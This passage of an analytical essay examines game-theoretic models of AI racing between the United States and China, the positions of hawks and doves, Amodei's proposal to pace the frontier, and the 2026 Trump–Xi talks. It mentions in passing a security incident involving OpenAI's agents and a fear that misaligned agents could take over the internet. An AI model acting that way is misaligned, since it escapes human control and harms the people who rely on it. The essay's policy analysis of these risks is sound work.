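Above that limit, slowing down unilaterally can still be worthwhile, but only for a leader and only until the rival catches up. Until then, the leader's pace determines how far capabilities run ahead of safety, so the leader can keep everyone safe by slowing down. This supports the strong conclusion only in a limited form, for a leader using up its lead. It gives a company that is level with a determined racer no reason to stop.

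Alignment difficulty has two opposite effects in this model. A higher hazard favours pacing, but slow safety research favours racing, because companies must give up more growth to stay level with the research. If g were 0.1 instead of 0.5, joint pacing would need a hazard of at least 0.18 rather than 0.1. So the companies may be less willing to hold back if alignment is hard mainly because the research takes a long time than if it is hard because mistakes are likely.

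An agreement to pace is also easier to sustain if it starts before capabilities pull ahead of safety. Once capabilities are far ahead, stopping does not end the danger, because existing systems remain unsafe until safety research catches up. Companies that wait lose growth while still risking disaster, and if the gap is large enough, even those following the pacing strategy keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh say their results might also apply to the United States and China. The companies in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, and players who cared about other people's losses would find pacing easier to sustain. But a government might care more than a company about falling behind, which would make pacing harder to sustain. The model's weakest assumption is that both companies know exactly how much capability is safe and face no danger below that level, since much of the real argument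 about AI is over where that level lies.

### How quickly cheating comes to light

A state or company that can cheat for longer before its rival responds gains a bigger lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) models two powers that have an agreement backed by AI chips that can report or restrict what their owners do with them. Each power either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it, and once the other finds out, both race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth U, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0.

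A race ends in catastrophe with probability P(doom). If it doesn't, the power that cheated first wins with probability q. The agreement is stable as long as

U × (1 − P(doom)) × q < 1

The speed of detection determines q, which is close to 50 per cent if the other power notices almost immediately and may be much higher if it takes a long time. The table shows the highest q at which the agreement survives.

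| P(doom) | Winning is worth 1.5 | Winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 53% |
| 10% | 74% | 56% |
| 20% | 83% | 63% |
| 33% | 100% | 75% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% |

Aarne and Petrie choose a value of 1.5 and a P(doom) of 10 per cent as a reasonable example, and conclude that a power would cheat only if it thought its odds of winning were about three to one. A more dangerous race allows slower detection. Once P(doom) exceeds one third, a power that values winning at 1.5 should not cheat even if it were sure to beat its rival. (The paper's text puts this limit at 1/U, or two thirds, but its inequality gives 1 − 1/U.)

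The same condition applies to a power deciding whether to sign. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would refuse if P(doom) were 10 per cent, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, which is more than 1. It would sign if P(doom) were above 17 per cent, or if the weaker side offered better terms.

Chips that only report violations leave each side with a large stock of unrestricted computing power, so if the agreement breaks down, the race that follows could be extremely fast. That raises P(doom), which makes the agreement more stable but its failure worse. Chips that block forbidden work would prevent most cheating, but a side that found a way around the block could gain a large lead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

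The weakest assumption here is that defeat is as bad as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie accept that states would probably rather lose to other people than be destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.25 instead of 0, the highest tolerable q in their example would fall from 74 to 69 per cent. The assumption therefore makes agreements look somewhat more stable than they would be. It also rules out the strong conclusion, as the same valuation did in the worked example.

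*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* reaches a similar result for hidden capabilities. In one version of the model, a company's new system becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create danger, only after a fixed delay. A company that stops pacing can race unnoticed during the delay and keep some of its lead, even if its rival then races too. In one example, joint pacing fails at any delay if the hazard is below a lower limit of 0.1, and survives any delay if the hazard is above an upper limit of 0.2. Between these limits, it survives a delay of up to about six months at a hazard of 0.11, three years at 0.15 and seven years at 0.18. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh name METR as an example.

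*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that cannot restart once they stop. When each learns about the other too slowly, neither expects the other to match its stop in time, and in some equilibria both race until disaster is certain. When information is good enough, both eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each would still rather stop second and waits for proof that the other has stopped.

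The same paper varies how confident each company is that its rival is rational. With low confidence, every equilibrium ends in certain disaster. With medium confidence, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high confidence, two rational companies very rarely race forever. So companies may keep racing even when the race is certain to end in disaster, if each thinks the other can't stop.

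Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal a state's secrets and leave it less secure. Katzke and Futerman expect this problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because a project would need huge data centres that rivals can already see. They add that this visibility could disappear if developers learned to train such systems with much less computing power or across many scattered sites.

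### Where the models agree and differ

| Model | Players | Where danger enters | Can danger make holding back the best reply to racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | Two states | Payoffs chosen by hand | No |
| Abraham and colleagues | Two countries | A fixed cost if anyone accelerates | No |
| Aarne and Petrie | Two powers with an agreement | The chance that a race ends in catastrophe | No |
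| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | The winner's risk, and the cost of losing control | Yes, above a high cost |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Two companies | A hazard while capabilities are ahead of safety | Only for a leader, until the rival catches up |

All five models support some version of the claim that danger makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. Even in the published version of Roussel and colleagues' formula, the Cooperation Threshold falls as the risk rises. This agreement is good support for the weak conclusion because the models differ so much in other ways. But they all assume that a race is more dangerous than restraint, so their results are not independent evidence.

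The models also agree that danger alone may not stop a race. Each has a range of risk in which mutual restraint and racing are both equilibria, so two sides that would both prefer to stop may keep racing because neither expects the other to stop. Within that range, inspections and reassurance can change the outcome without changing anyone's beliefs about how hard alignment is. Below it, the prize outweighs the danger, so promises are not enough and a government would have to change the payoffs, for example by threatening to punish cheating.

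The published models reach different conclusions about what a side should do if its rival will certainly race, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much danger a second racer adds. Abraham and colleagues assume it adds none. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, it adds a little. The earlier models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Stafford and colleagues, in which a developer without competitors takes no risks, assume it adds a great deal. No model bases this assumption on evidence about AI, so the models can't settle whether the strong conclusion is true.

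All five models have only two competitors, so the effect of adding more is another open question. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) lets the number of companies vary. Above a critical number, companies race even though they expect reaching artificial general intelligence to leave them worse off. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore fail to restrain the companies in either country unless the governments enforced it at home.

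In all five models, both sides also hold the same view of the danger. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues suggest studying differing beliefs in later work, and the payoffs in the RAND model show why such differences matter. Suppose one country puts the cost c at 0.3 and the other at 0.1, when accelerating brings a gain of 0.2. The more worried country would hold back if its rival did, but the other will accelerate whatever its rival does. If each knows what the other believes, the only equilibrium is a race.

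## What hawks and doves assume about technical risk

The American debate has four possible positions, depending on whether one thinks alignment is manageable and whether one thinks Beijing would return American restraint. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thought alignment was solvable and a safety treaty with China was fanciful. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks alignment needs many years of work and wants Washington to try very hard for a deal. Amodei distrusts Beijing and thinks careful developers can manage alignment, but he calls building AI too fast reckless, so he appears twice in the table below.

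The table applies the worked example to each position. People who think alignment is manageable put the race risk at 5 per cent, and people who think it very hard put it at 50 per cent. Those who expect Beijing to cheat still put the chance that it would reciprocate at 30 per cent, and those who do not expect cheating put it at 70 per cent.

| | Beijing would probably cheat | Beijing would probably reciprocate |
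|---|---|---|
| Alignment is manageable | Racing is better (0.57 against 0.38). Aschenbrenner; Amodei, if developers take their time | Holding back is better (0.62 against 0.57). No clear example |
| Alignment is very hard | Holding back is better (0.35 against 0.30). Amodei, if developers hurry | Holding back is better (0.61 against 0.30). Lifland, who thinks a deal possible but not assured |

Only one of the four positions favours racing. A second would too if its holders trusted Beijing less, because someone who puts the race risk at 50 per cent should still race if the chance that Beijing would reciprocate is below 23 per cent.

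Mike Johnson, Scott Bessent and Donald Trump all want the United States to stay ahead, but they are not in the table because their best-known statements on the subject leave out at least one of the two judgements.

### Politicians who want to win

The day after Amodei published his September essay, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that he opposed a moratorium on AI because "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). He wanted a solution to come from a meeting between the government and the companies rather than from Congress (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). Two days later he told reporters that the companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. He also expected Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another"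 about AI (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

In these remarks, Johnson neither denied nor estimated the danger. Leaving the decision to the companies is reasonable if the danger is small, or if competition doesn't push them to ignore it. A moratorium that binds only Americans would indeed help China, as he argues, but that has little bearing on a limit that binds both countries. He has not ruled out such a limit, since he expects the two presidents to exchange commitments.

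Some Republicans who want more regulation share his starting point. *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) quotes Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member and critic of the data centre boom. She wants guardrails that protect children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race".

Treasury Secretary Bessent told the Economic Club of New York in June 2026 that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). According to a Chinese account of the speech, he ranked this above worries about safety or lost jobs (观察者网, *美财长大放厥词*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

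Taken literally, that remark means a Chinese victory would be about as bad as loss of control. In that case, racing is never the worse choice against a rival that races regardless, so Bessent can conclude that the United States must keep up with such a China whatever he believes about alignment. His decision about whether to offer a deal still depends on those beliefs, because the riskier the race is, the less he needs to trust China for an offer to be worthwhile.

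His tone has softened since then. In mid-September he was open to discussing "shared risks" with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, in *Scoop*). In October he criticised "alarmism" but granted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). By November the two governments had a dialogue on what he called "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes exchanges on serious incidents and on how to test models before release, with no commitment to slow down.

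In the June speech, Bessent also said that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, and that the United States therefore had to stay ahead. If he is right, slowing down would weaken China's motive to bargain. But a lead can frighten the other side, as in Jervis's spiral model. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

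*Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump used that word on 14 September for fears that AI would destroy humanity. The same week he said that whoever wins AI wins, a remark that *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports with approval. By early November he was saying that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, 2026). So he went from denying the risk to thinking it manageable, but his concern about competition with China remained.

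### Hawks who discuss control

Aschenbrenner took loss of control seriously because controlling AI much smarter than people was an unsolved problem, and he thought things could easily go wrong if AI improved very fast. This was part of why he wanted the United States to be well ahead. He argued that a two-year lead would leave time for safety work that a two-month lead would not. He dismissed the idea of a treaty because he thought any government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see how much power it offered, and would be tempted to break the treaty.

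The argument for a lead works only if the lead lasts long enough to finish the safety work. Aschenbrenner's policy towards China therefore depends on how hard he thinks alignment is, although readers remember his essays mostly for their claims about China.

Some hawks write as if care and speed did not conflict. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) says the real threat to humanity is that Americans might panic, slow down and lose to China. He quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, who thinks the country must be as careful as humanly possible but cannot slow down. Brose says that a country that fell behind in missiles during the Cold War could build more, but one that falls behind in AI might never catch up, because better AI builds better AI and the leader's advantage keeps growing.

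Amodei's first reason for slowing down is the same process, which he calls recursive self-improvement. He fears that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. Brose and Amodei thus make nearly the same forecast about AI. They differ on whether the leader would still control a system that improves so quickly, as Brose's argument requires.

Leavy's argument also depends partly on how hard alignment is. He thinks there are two ways to win: supplying the open-weight model (one that anybody can download and modify) that everyone else builds on, or reaching superintelligence first. He objects that Amodei's plan threatens both. But reaching superintelligence first is a victory only for someone who can control it. His objection about open-weight models holds up better because it doesn't require superintelligence. He argues that China already leads in these models, and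 that rules requiring an owner who can withdraw a model would stop American companies from competing in them.

### Doves who think alignment is very hard

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and cannot choose what goals the systems end up with. They conclude that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would pursue its own goals and kill everyone, no matter which country built it.

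In the worked example, this means a race risk of 100 per cent and a lone-racer ratio of 1. The loss from false trust is then zero, the loss from false suspicion is 0.8, and required trust is zero. Holding back also saves no one if the rival goes on. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and want an international ban that states would enforce by bombing an illegal data centre if necessary. They are not in the table because their argument hardly depends on whether Beijing is trustworthy. It depends almost entirely on the technical claim, and people who reject that claim have little reason to accept the rest. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel rejects it, calling the book's thesis "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026).

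*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the same institute, is more explicit about the drawbacks. The proposed treaty would give up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. The paper acknowledges that the treaty could also help authoritarian governments in some ways, but argues that a race would be worse. A hawk could agree about all these drawbacks and still reject the treaty because they think a race is less dangerous than the paper claims.

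The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, makes a weaker technical claim. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Signers need only believe that nobody has yet shown alignment to be manageable, not that it is very hard. The demand also doesn't mention China. That helped people as different as the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the Trump ally Steve Bannon to sign, but it leaves open what a government should do if its rival refuses.

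Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. The pause is meant to gain time and convince China that the United States is serious. If the talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems set on racing whatever happens, the group thinks the United States should resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" and try to slow China down. Lifland thus accepts the weak conclusion but not the strong one, because he thinks alignment is very hard but would still race a rival that had shown it would not slow down.

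His plan also assumes that a government can find out what type of rival it faces. Pausing tests whether China will respond, but it gives up part of the American lead. The test is imperfect, because China might keep going just to see whether the Americans mean it.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the think tank IFP, the signatories claim that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to slow the process down is a good way to deal with those risks. They asked the American government to build that option through international coordination.

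They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone who expects Beijing to cheat can sign alongside someone who expects it to reciprocate, as long as both think the danger is serious. The disagreement returns when someone has to use the option to slow down, because the option's value depends on being able to check what the other side does. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, in Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, supports investing in tools for checking this but says the science of verification is still young.

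### Amodei, who fears both

Some people fear both loss of control and Chinese cheating. One response is to compete while making a rival's bid for dominance too dangerous to attempt. The Center for AI Safety recommended this to the American government in 2025, basing its advice on the sabotage strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. Amodei proposes slowing down, but only as much as the American lead allows.

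Amodei's view of Beijing changed little during 2026. In May, Anthropic published scenarios in which it insisted that democracies must lead. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He wanted democracies to share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, a plan the news site The Decoder called "Cold War logic in AI clothing". In September, he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger.

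His estimate of the danger from AI itself did change. In the June essay, he thought serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind" the biological ones, and he wanted AI regulated like aircraft, with mandatory outside tests and government power to block releases. He acknowledged that AI might soon need to be treated more like nuclear material, but he did not want to get ahead of the evidence. By September, faster progress and a security incident with OpenAI's agents had convinced him that companies had to slow down. He worried that within six to 12 months, a group of more capable agents that were just as misaligned could take over the entire internet.

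The September essay proposed three steps, which do not have to come in strict order.

The first is embedded evaluators. Each leading company would give an outside team, such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The team would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.

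The second is coordination within democracies. Companies would agree on common safety standards and limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this could break current law, so Amodei wants government support.

The third is global coordination, in which the United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify compliance. When Amodei restated the plan in November, he added that the United States should keep its export controls while it negotiates.

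A rule about China separates the first two steps from the third. Amodei wrote that any slowdown in the democracies must be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian states, a passage that Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. The first two steps require no trust in Beijing because they only use up that lead, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead.

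Whether the rule leaves enough time depends on how long the lead is. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two for alignment work. If the American lead is only a few months, his rule does not allow a slowdown that long, and the outcome then depends on the third step. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, which matters more as AI does more of the research. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith cites, that advantage is worth about two years, which would be just enough for Amodei but far too little for Lifland.

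In November, Amodei wrote that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and safe AI is possible. He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe safe AI was impossible, "we would stop". *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that a week later he supported a pause if it was part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he doubted such an agreement would last and preferred measures such as regulation and chip controls. His doubts explain why he called a pause infeasible, but calling it undesirable is harder to reconcile with supporting one on any terms.

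The promise to stop makes even his China policy conditional on alignment. If nobody can build safe AI, Anthropic can no longer justify building it by the need to get there before China. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he would stop if safety turned out to be impossible, but he doesn't say what level of risk between those two points would make him stop. Many of the people who worry him or work for him would put the danger in that range. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September that the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10 per cent, and that there was not yet a plan for aligning superintelligence. Smith (2026) reproduces the post in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

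A figure like Hubinger's isn't enough to decide the policy either, because the choice also depends on the value assigned to loss of control. At a race risk of 10 per cent, the required trust is 57 per cent in the original example but 19 per cent if loss of control is valued at −4.

### What his critics dispute

Hawks say that Amodei gives away too much. Leavy considers a slowdown self-sabotage, and Thiessen warns of handing the advantage to Beijing. The first two steps partly address these objections, since Amodei never proposed slowing down by more than the lead. A better hawkish objection is that nobody knows exactly how long the lead is, so a government that intends to slow down by no more than its lead could exceed it by mistake.

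Lifland says the plan would gain too little time. In his November essay, Amodei suggested a law barring a much more capable model from helping to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. On generous assumptions, the AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept it up throughout. Postponing one large training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The group stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, but the delays still come to much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for, and Lifland doesn't think even that would be enough.

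That disagreement is almost purely technical. Lifland and Amodei both distrust the Chinese leadership enough to want verification, and neither would let the United States fall behind a rival determined to race. If Amodei came to think alignment needed ten years, he would have to put a deal with China first under his rule about the lead, as Lifland does.

Other critics think Amodei's distrust of China is the mistake. Shultz objects to his contrast between Chinese projects and American companies that "are carefully preventing" alignment risks. Shultz says that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned, and that the claim about American companies is plainly untrue. The September essay supports Shultz on the second point, because it describes a serious failure at OpenAI and milder ones across the industry, including at Anthropic. Shultz also thinks a hostile tone damages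 relations with the country whose cooperation matters most.

Mowshowitz defends part of Amodei's answer on China, agreeing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He disagrees with Amodei's optimism about alignment, and suspects that Amodei could not easily give it up.

### Whether belief drives policy

Anthropic's strategy is to build the most capable models and pull other companies towards better safety practices. Amodei holds that careful work can make AI safe enough, and Mowshowitz says he "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify that strategy. Amodei might then hold the belief because of the strategy. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar point about money, noting that Amodei's worries have not led him to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.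 Goertzel goes further and reads the whole call for a slowdown as self-deception.

In several cases, opinions match interests. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported pacing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had opposed it two days before Amodei's essay appeared. Nvidia sells chips to companies that are racing, while a company near the front gains from a rule that slows everyone and preserves their order.

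But self-interest explains less than it seems to. Hubinger and Amodei work for the same company and describe the danger very differently. In June, Anthropic was already ahead and already favoured export controls, but Amodei was not yet asking anyone to slow down. By September his view of the danger had changed, while the company's position and his view of China had changed little. This is what we would expect if technical beliefs drive policy, and it is the best evidence for that among the cases here. However, it relies on Amodei's account of his own reasons, and public pressure was rising at the same time. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned with a public warning only days before the essay.

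Bessent and Trump seem to fit the opposite pattern. Both spoke more seriously about the risks in the autumn than they had before, but neither accepted a slowdown. The White House took smaller steps, though. Amodei credits it with an incident hotline with China and with an accord that recommended measures like embedded evaluators.

An unchanged policy doesn't prove that technical belief has no influence, though. In the worked example, an official who sees only a 20 per cent chance that Beijing would reciprocate should race until the race risk passes about 54 per cent. Such an official could go from calling the danger a hoax to putting it at 50 per cent and still have no reason to change course. To find out whether belief matters, someone would have to ask what level of danger, if any, would change the official's mind.

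Opinion surveys could test the same thing among the public, but only if they asked the same people how likely loss of control is, whether Beijing would keep a bargain, and whether the United States should race. Polls on related subjects are a poor substitute. For example, the Chinese report on Bessent's June speech mentions strong American opposition to data centres, but people oppose them because of jobs, water use and electricity prices as well as safety. Even a survey with all three questions would show only which opinions go together. A person who wants to beat China may play down the danger for that reason, so researchers would have to survey the same people again after a serious AI incident to see which answer changed first.

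## How the rival's own view of alignment changes the odds

Chinese officials have their own beliefs about how hard alignment is, and these affect whether Beijing would keep to a limit. A rival that fears losing control of its AI has less reason to cheat, so the race risk and the chance that the rival is a reciprocator are linked, although the worked example treated them as separate numbers.

### When fear is enough to stop a rival cheating

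Suppose the rival values the outcomes as the government does in the worked example, from 1 for its own safe win down to 0 for loss of control. It has its own estimate of the race risk, p, which need not match the government's. If the government holds back and the rival secretly races, the rival wins unless it loses control, which happens with probability kp, where k is the lone-racer ratio. For the rival, then,

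value of cheating = 1 − kp

value of restraint = 0.8

Cheating pays only while kp is below 0.2, so the rival has no reason to cheat once its estimate of p exceeds 0.2/k.

| Lone-racer ratio (k) | Rival's estimate of p above which cheating doesn't pay | Government's estimate of p above which holding back is better even against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 67% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 80% |
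| 0.75 | 27% | 89% |
| 1 | 20% | never |

With a ratio of 0.5, a rival that puts the race risk above 40 per cent would rather keep its word. With a ratio of 1, anything above 20 per cent is enough, because a lone racer is in as much danger as two. With a ratio of zero a lone racer is perfectly safe, so no race risk deters it, however high. (The same goes for any ratio below 0.2.)

The two thresholds move in opposite directions, which is a problem for anyone who favours restraint. A low ratio makes holding back more useful against a defector, but it also makes cheating safer for the rival. Suppose both sides put the race risk at 50 per cent. If the ratio is 0.25 and the rival defects, the government's restraint cuts the danger from 50 to 12.5 per cent, but the rival can get 0.875 by cheating and only 0.8 by keeping its word. If the ratio is 1, the rival gets only 0.5 by cheating, but if it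 cheats anyway, the government's restraint does not reduce the danger.

The conflict is probably milder in practice. The main reason to expect a low ratio is that a developer with nobody close behind can take its time. A rival that cheats has to hurry, because it needs to build a lead before the other side finds out. The ratio may therefore be higher for a rival that races in secret than for one that races openly against a side that has stopped.

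Inspections can also make up for a rival's lack of fear. If the government notices cheating at once and starts racing too, the rival ends up in an ordinary race, which is always worth less to it than restraint. With a ratio of 0.5, a rival that puts the race risk at 5 per cent will keep its word if it thinks the chance of immediate discovery is at least 43 per cent. The required chance falls to 24 per cent at a race risk of 20 per cent, and to 12 per cent at a race risk of 30 per cent.

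These figures assume that the rival likes the deal as much as the government does. If the deal is worth only 0.4 to the rival because it would keep the rival in second place, the rival gains from cheating until kp reaches 0.6. With a ratio of 0.5, it gains from cheating however high it estimates the race risk. But a rival that likes the deal and values loss of control at −4 stops gaining from cheating at a race risk of only 8 per cent.

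### Two kinds of racing rival

A rival may race because it thinks alignment is easy, or because it sees the danger and accepts it. Both kinds of rival look like defectors from outside, but different things would change their minds.

With a ratio of 0.5, a rival that puts the race risk at 10 per cent values cheating at 0.95 and restraint at 0.8. If tests or accidents convinced it that the race risk was 45 per cent, it would value cheating at only 0.775 and would prefer restraint without anyone having to threaten it.

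A rival might already put the race risk at 45 per cent but value the deal at only 0.4, perhaps because its leaders can't bear to come second. Cheating would again be worth 0.775 to it. Convincing it that a race was certain to end in disaster would lower that figure only to 0.5, still above the deal's 0.4. Stopping it from cheating would take an added penalty of at least 0.375 or a better deal.

A threat could backfire against a rival that thinks alignment is easy, because the rival may take it as proof that the talk of danger was an excuse to hold it down. If the rival already believes in the danger and is racing anyway, patient briefings on alignment would only give it more time to build a lead. The rival's spending on safety may help tell the two cases apart, since a state that believes in the danger has good reason to work hard on control, while a state that sees no danger does not.

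If the rival is open to persuasion, evidence that alignment is hard strengthens the case for holding back in two ways, because it raises both the estimated race risk and the chance that the rival will reciprocate. The optimistic official in the worked example saw a 40 per cent chance that Beijing would reciprocate, and would have held back only if the race risk rose above 30 per cent. If the same evidence also worried Beijing and raised the chance of reciprocation to 50 per cent, a race risk of 20 per cent would be enough, because the required trust at that level is 48 per cent. Reassuring evidence would lower both the estimated race risk and the chance of reciprocation.

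(An official who is merely unsure about alignment can still use an average race risk. Suppose Beijing would reciprocate with a probability of 60 per cent if the race risk is 50 per cent, and 20 per cent if it is 5. Taking this link into account shifts the comparison between racing and holding back by less than 0.005.)

### The meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the May summit in Beijing, the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue with the United States but gave no dates. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that the American government had issued no similar statement.

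On 24 September, before talks in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi seemed to disagree, saying the same day that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to limits. According to China's record of the talks, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), the two sides can also continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. That part of the record has little bearing on loss of control, because misuse is something people do with AI.

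The summit's practical result was a channel for handling AI-related incidents, which both governments announced on 26 September along with faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthrough, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The channel could matter more than it seems to, because if each side honestly reports its own accidents, the other will get evidence about alignment that doesn't come from its rival's speeches. Such evidence might lead a rival who thinks alignment is easy to reconsider.

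The two governments gave quite different accounts of their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both leaders had a strong interest in superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. He said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he said he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

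China's own account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has only one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention guardrails or military AI. It presents the sentence as Xi's view, although it reports elsewhere that the two sides agreed on an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The claim that Beijing accepted a particular limit therefore rests on what Trump and Bessent said.

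Even if both American accounts are right, neither agreement would slow AI development. A state can keep humans in charge of its missiles and still develop AI as fast as possible. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for human control with Trump's warning, during the same visit, that regulation could hamper innovation. In public, at least, Xi sounded more worried than Trump about losing control.

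### The slowdown debate as containment

Chinese commentators were much less sympathetic to American warnings. On 14 September, two days before the Global Times commented, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the calls to slow down by saying that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI well.

*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, argued that Amodei and Johnson both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance, one by calling for a slowdown and the other by refusing a moratorium. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told the paper that no company would actually slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving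 excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Another trade researcher, Zhou Mi, thought Americans assume that other countries will do to them what they would do to others.

The article's best evidence is Amodei's own essay, in which he called for both a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China. The article is weaker because none of the experts discusses whether the danger is real, and a self-serving warning can still be correct. The three experts who spoke to the paper also work on telecoms and trade, not on building AI models.

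If Chinese leaders see the debate this way, they will regard the United States as a defector whose offers of restraint are a trick, and they will fear being cheated just as some American officials do. They will also expect any deal to freeze China in second place. In the worked example, such a deal is worth only 0.4 to the rival and, with a ratio of 0.5, no amount of fear makes the rival keep its word.

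The containment reading also makes American evidence about alignment less persuasive. Someone who thinks American companies would issue warnings whether or not the danger was real has no reason to believe in the danger because of those warnings. Evidence from Chinese laboratories, or from experiments that Chinese researchers can repeat, would probably be needed to persuade them.

### How far public statements reveal belief

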